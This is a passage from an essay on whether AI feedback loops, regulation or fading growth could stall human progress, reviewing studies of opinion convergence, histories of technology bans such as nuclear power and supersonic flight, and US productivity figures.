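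Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a more conditional result with a different model. Each person receives one clue at the start, then learns only from other people and from an AI trained on people's current views. If the AI retrains slowly, its designers can choose training data that bring the final consensus closer to the truth in a wide range of societies. If it retrains quickly, no choice of data does this reliably, because the AI mostly learns opinions it has just helped form. The consensus is permanent in this model only because no new evidence arrives, so the result is informative about accuracy but not permanence.

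### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and gave advice, and the simulated people updated their views. Another model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

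On all four topics, the group's opinions lost most of their variety and converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two opposing clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs.

However, the instructions made this outcome likely. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, and required them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex. Nobody received any new evidence during the simulation. The result shows that language models will converge when told to consult an expert and pick a side. It is much weaker evidence about people, who can ignore a chatbot, talk to each other or notice that it was wrong.

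### What ChatGPT users wrote about

The most direct evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over 12 months. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad categories at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random usually shared only a very broad category. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

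If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It did fall among messages to GPT-4, but it rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model. The researchers also predicted that the trend would turn downward whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, since developers would have trained that version on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches they had data on.

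They then followed heavy users to check whether the same individuals became less varied after a switch. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure, which covered 181 users, just missed significance (p = 0.07).

A sudden change in the trend on the date of a version switch is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences on users change slowly. But newer training data is only one of many differences between versions. If the new version refused more requests about religion, or handled some political questions better, users might ask about a narrower range of subjects without changing their beliefs. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments.

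The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, which is a poor guide to what they believe. Two users who argued opposite sides of the abortion debate would look very similar. The data therefore fit the first stages of the loop, but they do not show that anyone's beliefs converged or that later models learned from the change.

### Whether science is narrowing

One early sign of stalled scientific inquiry would be researchers crowding into fewer topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They used one language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI, and another to represent every paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space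 than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of the subfields examined. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that researchers were working on similar problems but engaging less with one another's work.

Individual scientists still have good reasons to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues attribute the crowding largely to the availability of data, since AI is most useful where data are plentiful. Unlike the mechanism in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, this one doesn't require AI to change anyone's beliefs. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older kinds of AI, and Hao and colleagues could not fully establish cause and effect.

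AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could be more tightly clustered without making science as a whole any narrower. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from across science, published from 2015 to 2025, measuring how much randomly chosen papers in each discipline overlapped in their words and technical terms. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics hardly changed. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

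In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall faster after 2022, as expected from the loop, but much of that fall came from standard passages about licensing, publishing details and authors' roles. When the researchers removed 105 common phrases of this kind, the trend became much closer to the steady ones in physics and mathematics.

This is the best evidence so far against a general narrowing of science, but it could miss some kinds of narrowing. Two random papers in a discipline have so little in common that a specialty could narrow considerably without changing the average much. Three years is also a short time, since a study published in 2025 may have begun before its authors used language models.

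### People's ideas and models' answers

Experiments on creative tasks find a much clearer effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people who worked with generative AI produced less diverse ideas. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than people's ideas in all five datasets, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. But people may be as original as before when they brainstorm without a chatbot the next day, so similar answers on one task don't establish a lasting change in how they think.

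Language models' answers may be getting more varied. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics and divided the answers into 70 million claims. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety as the actual answers. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones in three of the four families tested. One would expect the opposite if each generation were learning from an increasingly uniform public, although better training methods could be hiding such an effect.

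The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the top results of an ordinary web search scored 3,110, about 19% more. Giving models web pages to read made their answers more diverse. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-generated text came to dominate the web.

### What could reverse the loop

These studies measure falls in variety during a single task, over several months or across a few decades of papers. None measures how hard it would be to recover that variety, so they provide no estimate of an exit rate, the chance per year that a society leaves the state it is in. The falls could be the start of lock-in or a passing fashion.

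Bekkerman and colleagues found that the word "delve" was nearly absent from scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. They suggest it dropped because developers updated their models and people became more aware of AI-written text. Only 71 words rose and fell this way, while 796 others surged after 2022 without such a drop. Changes in vocabulary are also much easier to notice and undo than changes in belief.

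Rival models might help a society recover if they really differ. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small language model, then trained the copies for ten rounds on the text they had collectively produced. A single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text at first but soon deteriorated. Four models did best overall across the ten rounds, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Adding 10% original text in each round also helped, but less than having several different models.

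The models were tiny by current standards, and they differed because the researchers trained each one on different text. Competing companies train on much of the same internet text, and Hodel and West describe today's large models as producing broadly similar outputs. Five popular chatbots might therefore provide little more variety than one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* also supports deliberate variety. In its model, separate AI systems trained on local or specialised knowledge improve learning even if they retrain quickly, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

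New data would not always keep beliefs from narrowing. In the model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, new measurements arrive every round, but recycled opinions outweigh them. People or AI systems would also have to recognise when a report only repeats an earlier one. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained models to discount repeated reports and tested them in a simulated loop. On average, this reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 77% in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another. The test shows that models can learn to avoid double counting, but it doesn't show how real users would respond, because the simulated people followed a simple formula.

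Scientists can also escape the loop because a failed experiment or a collapsed bridge provides evidence that no chatbot has filtered. Moral and political opinions rarely face such tests, so the loop seems more likely to lock in a society's values than to halt its technological progress. Even then, nobody would be protecting those values from change, so a dissident could still publish and a company could still train a model with unusual views. But a temporary narrowing could have permanent effects if it happened just before someone built an institution designed to last, because the founders would preserve whatever values the loop had left them with.

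### If people stop working things out for themselves

Inquiry could also stall because people find it easier to ask an AI than to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which people who work out their own problems also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. Good AI advice gives them less reason to make the effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people give up that effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets high-quality personal advice.

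*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) challenges the model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and points out that nobody has measured how readily people would reduce their effort. The assumption about AI is already wrong in some cases. For example, Hao and colleagues mention that AI has discovered new methods of matrix multiplication, which anyone can use. If AI can replenish general knowledge as people stop contributing to it, the collapse need not happen.

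In the model, better ways of sharing human knowledge always make a society more resilient. But MIT's summary of the work also recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Accelerationists would probably see a permanent cap as the kind of halt they fear, imposed to prevent stagnation that might never happen.

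## How regulation could stop a technology, and whether past bans lasted

The fear that a cap on AI would be permanent comes largely from the history of nuclear power. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission" and will next try to outlaw fusion. He also claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. In its strong form, the principle requires anyone introducing a technology to prove beforehand that it is safe. His claim is doubtful, since historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, especially clean-air rules. His prediction about fusion so far looks wrong too. In April 2023, six months before the manifesto appeared, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under the lighter rules it uses for particle accelerators, and Congress confirmed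 that choice in 2024.

### What accelerationists say about law

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord expect regulators to get things wrong because officials use simple models of a system too complicated to steer, information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top affects everything below. They think even a state that watched everyone would fail, because its planners could act only on models simple enough for people to understand. These reasons don't show that mistakes would last, since a clumsy regulator might repeal a useful rule as easily as keep a harmful one. For a mistake to last, something has to protect it from correction. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", which fits poorly with any fear of a permanent halt.

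Andreessen's own recent statements are broader and milder. In an interview for The a16z Show, *Marc Andreessen* (February 2026), he says that American productivity grew about three times as fast between 1880 and 1930, and about twice as fast between 1930 and 1970, as it has since 1971. He blames the slowdown mainly on the rapid growth of laws and regulations since the 1970s. In his account, Americans decided they didn't want nuclear power, a space programme or cars that went faster than 55 miles an hour, and so got rapid progress in chips and software and stagnation nearly everywhere else.

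By his own figures, productivity growth had already fallen by a third around 1930, four decades before the regulations he blames. Those figures may be wrong, because the economist Robert Gordon's widely used estimates put the fastest growth between 1920 and 1970. One of the restrictions he cites, the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, also ended. Congress imposed it in 1974 to save fuel, loosened it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995.

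Andreessen doesn't predict a halt either. He says in the same interview that he isn't calling for an end to all regulation, and he expects the future to be a "muddle" that disappoints both the optimists and the doomsayers. In June 2026, he again described many of the biggest barriers to progress as institutional, including regulation and infrastructure constraints, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

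His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has turned the general complaint into proposals for legislation. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) argued on the firm's behalf that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI but not the development of models.

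a16z's fullest plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (December 2025), accepts more regulation than that slogan suggests. Congress would set any rules for developing models, and states could still punish harmful uses. Developers of the more powerful models would have to disclose basic facts, such as who built a model and what it is for. A federal office would test whether models could help with biological attacks or evade human control. The firm's main worry is that start-ups can't afford the compliance costs that large companies can, which would leave a few big companies in control of the market, a bad outcome but well short of an end to progress.

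David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026, objects mainly to making companies ask permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that when two AI companies asked for help in slowing down together, Sacks told them they were free to slow down by themselves. He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

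Liability law doesn't require companies to prove safety in advance, but it can also halt an industry. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It resumed production only after Congress passed a law in 1994 barring most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old.

In October 2026 Sacks objected to a draft bill that would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Falling computing prices support his prediction. In 2023 a training run of that size needed roughly $10 million of computing. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, about its average pace since 1945, the same run will cost about $600,000 ten years later. The rule would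 then cover far more companies without anyone having voted to tighten it. Lawmakers can avoid this by allowing the threshold to be adjusted. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and it allows the European Commission to change it.

### How a restriction could tighten and then stay

None of these statements fully explains how a scare could become a permanent halt, but critics of regulation have long described parts of the process, which some call a regulatory ratchet. It starts when an accident, or the fear of one, leads lawmakers to require developers to show that a technology is safe before using it. This can be very hard, because much of the evidence about safety comes from use.

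Officials who decide whether there is enough evidence to approve a technology face lopsided incentives. Milton and Rose Friedman used the US Food and Drug Administration to illustrate this in *Free to Choose* (1980). An official who approves a dangerous drug will see its victims on the front page. If the same official blocks a drug that would have saved thousands of people, hardly anyone will find out, and most of the people who die won't know that it could have saved them.

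Suppose a new reactor would bring $50 million in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, so the public gains if the reactor goes ahead. Now suppose the official in charge would get all the blame for an accident but credit for only a tenth of the benefits. That official would weigh $5 million of benefit against $10 million of expected harm, so the safe choice would be to refuse the reactor or ask for another study.

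Each extra study or safety feature raises the price. Some customers buy something else, weaker companies leave the business, and experienced engineers retire without training successors. This raises costs again, because engineers on the next project have to relearn what the retired ones knew.

The final step, the disappearance of the industry, matters most for permanence. While an industry is large, its owners and workers have a strong reason to fight a costly rule. Once they have gone, the people who would gain from repeal are mostly future customers and engineers who don't know they would benefit. Any remaining companies may even like the rule because it keeps out competitors. The technology could then stay abandoned even if no one still held the original fear.

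The process can fail at any of these steps. For example, AIDS patients who knew which drugs they were waiting for surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 and blamed its officials for delay. In 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases, and Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Review times fell sharply over the following years. These changes happened because the people harmed by delay were alive, angry and easy to identify, which is rarely true of people who would have benefited from a reactor that nobody built.

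### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear power fits the ratchet better than any other case. In 1973 the government's Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first American reactor started after 1978 to produce power, and it did so in 2023.

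No law banned reactors, but each one needed a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975. The commission added many requirements after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the reactors under construction at the time of the accident typically cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones.

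Regulation was probably not the only cause of the increase. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. It also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this. The effects of regulation and indirect expenses are hard to separate, because a company that has to redesign a half-built plant to meet a new rule will also pay more for engineers and supervisors.

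A later episode fits the accelerationist account less well. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new large reactors. Utilities finished two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4, and spent about $9 billion on another two in South Carolina before abandoning them. Most of the other licences never led to construction, largely because natural gas had become cheap. Permission was therefore no longer the main obstacle, although past regulation may have helped make American reactors so expensive that licences were of little use.

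Vogtle also shows how the loss of skills delayed reactor construction and made it more expensive without making it impossible. The project finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. Nobody in the country had recent experience of starting and finishing such a plant, so the builders had to relearn the work at great expense.

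Policy has since moved quickly in the other direction. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors and told the NRC to work more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and he set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In early 2026 the NRC gave the company TerraPower permission to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. So far the results are mostly plans and permits, and the newest large reactor in the country is still Vogtle 4, which began commercial operation in April 2024.

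The pressure for this change came partly from outside the nuclear industry. Technology companies want steady power for data centres. In September 2024, about 45 years after the accident at Three Mile Island, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the site's undamaged reactor, which its owner had closed in 2019 and now plans to restart. The deal counts against the ratchet's last step, which assumes that nobody with money and influence will want a technology back once its own industry has shrunk.

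### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany offers a clear example of a temporary measure that became permanent. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition voted to let the country's reactors run for longer than a 2002 law allowed. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel announced a three-month moratorium and ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down, and they never restarted. At the end of June parliament voted to close the rest in stages by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, delayed a few months by the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

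The Greens had campaigned against nuclear power for three decades, and the 2002 law had already banned new plants, so the moratorium mostly returned Germany to an older plan on a faster schedule. Little of this looks like a slow build-up of paperwork. German courts later ruled that the authorities had shut down the Biblis plant unlawfully, but it stayed closed.

A future German government could quickly repeal the ban on nuclear power and still struggle to find anyone to operate a reactor. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. These companies once fought the closures, but they are now dismantling the plants and have repeatedly said that they don't want to run them again.

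### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land since April 1973. The harm from these flights was real and common. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to test the public's tolerance, and at the end about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise.

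The rule is flawed because it limits speed regardless of noise. Making an aircraft quieter did not exempt it, so manufacturers had little reason to develop one that was. A rule like this could plausibly preserve the problem that justified it. In January 2025 the company Boom Supersonic, which needed special permission for the flight, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over California. No audible boom reached the ground, because at the right height and speed the atmosphere bends the sound upwards.

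The ban doesn't fully explain the failure of supersonic travel. It allowed supersonic flights over the oceans, and Concorde regularly crossed the Atlantic. In January 1973, before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, citing its poor economics. But the ban prevented anyone from finding out whether a better aircraft would be profitable over land.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a limit on noise. The order calls for a final noise standard by June 2027. No company yet has a supersonic airliner ready to carry passengers, so even a complete repeal would have no visible effect for several years.

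### Pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped and restarted their own work more than once. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. They also proposed an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by bacteria carrying a human gene.

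The US government's pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer, and the government later imposed another. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, once they had a new system for reviewing such proposals. In May 2025, President Trump again suspended federal funding, this time for a broader category of dangerous research, while officials wrote a stricter policy.

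Restrictions on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes have been much more stable. After the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, many countries outlawed the cloning of people, and European states signed a treaty against it the next year. About 70 countries prohibit doctors from starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Since December 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the annual budget that prevents the FDA from considering applications to do this. The clause expires unless renewed, and Congress has kept renewing it.

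A Chinese court sentenced the researcher He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Britain prohibits heritable genetic changes, but in 2015 parliament made an exception only for mitochondrial donation, after lobbying by parents at risk of passing on a fatal disease. The procedure replaces a small amount of faulty DNA with a donor's, a change that girls can pass on. In 2025, doctors in Britain reported that eight healthy children had been born through it.

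| Restriction | Start | Legal form | Scope | Later history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear power | Tighter rules in the 1970s, especially after 1979 | Licensing; no outright ban | New reactors in the United States | New licences from 2012; easier licensing from 2024; two new large reactors so far |
| German nuclear power | March 2011 | Three-month order, then a law | All reactors in Germany | Last reactors closed in April 2023; no reversal |
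| Supersonic flight | April 1973 | Aviation rule | Civil flights over US land | Presidential order to repeal in June 2025; final noise standard due by June 2027 |
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Voluntary agreement among scientists | Certain experiments worldwide | Over by February 1975, after a conference agreed on safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Pause in US federal funding | Some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Over in December 2017, after a new review system; broader suspension from May 2025 |
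| Human cloning | 1997–98 in most places | National laws, a European treaty, US funding limits | Many countries | No major reversal |
| Heritable genetic changes | 1990s in much of Europe; December 2015 in the United States | National laws; yearly US budget clause | About 70 countries | Mostly still in force; British exception in 2015 |

### Why some of these ended

An expiry date does not seem to be enough to keep a ban temporary. The German moratorium had one and became permanent, and the American budget clause on embryos expires every year, but Congress keeps renewing it. An expiry date only forces a decision, and the people deciding may prefer to continue the ban.

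The recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly mostly because the scientists who imposed it were pausing their own research and wanted to get back to work. They understood the risk and had planned a meeting to find acceptable rules. The gain-of-function pause was similar in that funded researchers were waiting for officials to finish a review. In Germany, by contrast, the most committed supporters of the moratorium had wanted to close the reactors for good long before Fukushima.

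Whether a ban lasts also depends on whether evidence can answer the objection behind it. Worries about escaped bacteria faded as laboratories gained experience, but someone who thinks cloning a child is wrong in itself will not change their mind because the procedure has become safer. They might for other reasons. Public opinion on test-tube babies shifted after the first one was born in 1978, but a ban on cloning prevents the births that might cause a similar shift.

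The older restrictions came under pressure when someone powerful began to want what they prevented. Data centres needed electricity, Boom needed a market for its aircraft, and American politicians worried about falling behind China. Cessna had survived by selling jets and could lobby for the law that let it make small aircraft again. This suggests that a rich neighbouring industry is more likely to end a ban than what remains of the industry the ban damaged. The wait for repeal can therefore be very long, because nobody controls when such an ally will appear.

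These causes are guesses, because there are only seven cases and they differ in many ways. Someone could probably argue equally well that the outcomes depended on which party was in power.

### Forgotten bans and other countries

The more serious problem is selection bias. Writers on regulation cite these cases because they are famous, and a ban tends to become famous by lasting a long time or by blocking something exciting. Few people remember that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research in 1976 and allowed them again within a year. Cambridge now has one of the world's largest clusters of biotechnology companies.

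Unlike Germany's nuclear ban, several less famous restrictions on nuclear power were lifted after decades, though usually no new reactor has been built yet. After a 1980 referendum, Swedish politicians decided to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacement reactors. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. In the United States, Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed state limits on new plants between 2016 and 2022, while California's 1976 law is still in force.

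The bias can also run the other way. The most effective ban might be one that nobody notices, because it stops a technology before anyone knows what it could do. For both reasons, counting the rows in the table would not give a reliable exit rate. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that governments have restricted, and the oldest restriction in the table is only about half a century old.

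Most of the cases share another limitation as evidence about humanity as a whole, which is that the bans were national. While Americans and Germans turned away from nuclear power, France came to get most of its electricity from it, South Korea learned to build reactors more cheaply, and China now has more under construction than any other country.

Engineers in one country can also revive work abandoned in another. American engineers ran an experimental molten-salt reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. About half a century later, Chinese engineers built a small one on the same principle. A Chinese pebble-bed plant that began producing power in 2021 descends from a German reactor that ran from 1967 to 1988. The original teams had mostly retired or died by then, but their designs and published results survived. This is good evidence that a technology can survive the loss of its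 specialists.

Speed is a greater worry, because a national ban in a leading country can delay a technology for the whole world, even though it can't forbid it elsewhere. Research tends to cluster in a few places with the right money, people and institutions, and when one of those places stops, the work doesn't simply move abroad. Other countries were free to pursue these designs in the 1970s, but for decades hardly anyone got far with them.

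Much longer bans have also given way to outside pressure. In the 1630s Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and restricted the building of large ships. These rules lasted for over two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived that Japan could not match, and the government lifted its limits on shipbuilding within months. A worldwide ban would face no outside pressure, so none of these cases can show how long one would last.

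Even a permanent, worldwide ban on one technology would leave others free to advance. Replying to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) noted that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, nearly as much as the total capacity of all nuclear plants. The price of solar power had plummeted after generous early support from governments. People who wanted cheap, clean electricity in 1975 have since got much of it from a source few would have predicted. AI may be harder to replace because it can speed up research in nearly every other field, so a ban on AI would hold back more progress than a ban on reactors or aircraft.

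### What regulation costs innovation

Economists have measured some of the damage that regulation does to innovation, usually by studying ordinary rules. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) examines French labour law, which imposes many obligations, such as setting up a works council, once a company reaches 50 employees. If these obligations discourage innovation, companies just below the threshold should be reluctant to invent things that would make them grow past it.

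The researchers found that the share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for their products rose, companies of that size also responded with fewer new patents than others did. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the country by a little over 5%. The loss was concentrated in minor improvements. Companies near the limit still pursued radical inventions, perhaps because only a large gain was worth the new obligations.

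The comparison around the limit is convincing because companies with 49 and 51 employees are otherwise much alike. The national figure is less certain because it depends on the model. Either way, it measures the effect of a steady burden. If an economy would grow by 1.5% a year without the rules, and growth falls in proportion to innovation, it would grow by about 1.42% with them. After a century it would be about 8% smaller than without them, and it would reach that higher level less than six years later. For the people who live through it, this is a larger loss than most policies cause, but the economy would keep growing.

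Regulation had a much larger effect in medicine. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. This is almost exactly how the ratchet begins. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half. Critics replied that some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller.

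The 1962 requirement is still in force, but the number of new drugs approved each year did not keep falling. In recent years the FDA has approved around 50 a year, about three times as many as in the years just after the law. It might have approved far more without the requirement, but this history shows that a heavy burden of proof need not keep shrinking an industry until nothing remains.

A burden like this could end progress altogether only if it kept growing faster than companies and researchers adapted to it. Andreessen claims that regulation has grown exponentially since the 1970s, and he cites the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. The annual total rose from about 20,000 pages in 1970 to about 87,000 in 1980, fell below 50,000 by 1986, and first passed 100,000 in 2024. Page counts are a crude measure, partly because the Register also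 includes repeals, but growth of about a fifth over the 44 years from 1980 to 2024 is too slow to justify worry about exponential growth.

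## How growth could fade without any ban

Growth could still slow to almost nothing even if accelerationists persuaded governments never to restrict any technology. New ideas might become too hard to find, or too few people might be left to look for them.

### The great stagnation

Cowen blamed the slowdown mostly on earlier success. The description of his 2011 book, quoted by Econlib (2011), lists free land, immigrant labour and powerful new technologies as the "low-hanging fruit" that Americans had enjoyed since at least the seventeenth century, and says the country is on a "technological plateau". Cowen dated the change to 1973. A Cato Institute review quotes his calculation that the median family would have earned over $90,000 if its income had kept growing at the earlier post-war rate. The actual figure at the time was about $60,000.

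The reviewer points out that GDP per person had grown fairly well since 1973. A shortage of inventions should slow the growth of average and median incomes alike, so part of the gap Cowen found probably has more to do with who received the gains than with technology.

Thiel's version makes an exception for computers, but he argues in a passage discussed in *Whither Hence?* that sluggishness elsewhere cancelled out their economic benefits. The economist Robert Gordon made the most detailed case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that electric light, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. His main evidence is total factor productivity (TFP), the ratio of output to the labour and capital that produce it, which economists use as a rough measure of technology. He estimates that it grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as it had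 between 1920 and 1970.

Neither Cowen nor Gordon predicted permanent stagnation. Cowen promised in his subtitle that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better". Gordon's forecast covered only 2015 to 2040, when he expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2% a year.

### What the productivity figures show

So far growth has beaten Gordon's forecast, though he used a somewhat broader measure than the official one for businesses. These averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and cover American businesses outside farming:

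| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in TFP, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Output per hour was still growing at about this pace in 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter and has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Output per hour doubles in about 32 years at that rate, compared with about 47 years at the previous period's 1.5%.

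This doesn't refute the stagnation thesis, because the average since 1947 includes the slow decades that Cowen and Gordon complain about. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, a speech by New York Fed president John Williams (2026), describes two fast eras, from the war to the early 1970s and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Productivity grew by around 3% a year in those eras and around 1.5% at other times. The current rate is roughly halfway between those rates. TFP growth has also recovered less than growth in output per hour, and it slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025.

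Williams also warns that forecasters usually take years to notice a change in the trend. Annual growth has ranged from minus 2% to 7%, which hides any gradual shift. In the 1970s the White House's economic advisers lowered their estimates of the trend slowly and then cut them sharply in 1979, long after the slowdown had begun. Someone looking at the figures for 2026 could easily miss a slowdown or a speedup in the same way.

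*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. The clearest signs of an effect are in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

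### A model in which ideas get harder to find

These figures describe a few decades in one country. To ask whether growth could fade for good, economists use models in which it comes from people discovering ideas. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives a simple version. Let A be the stock of knowledge, N the number of people looking for ideas, and α a constant:

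growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

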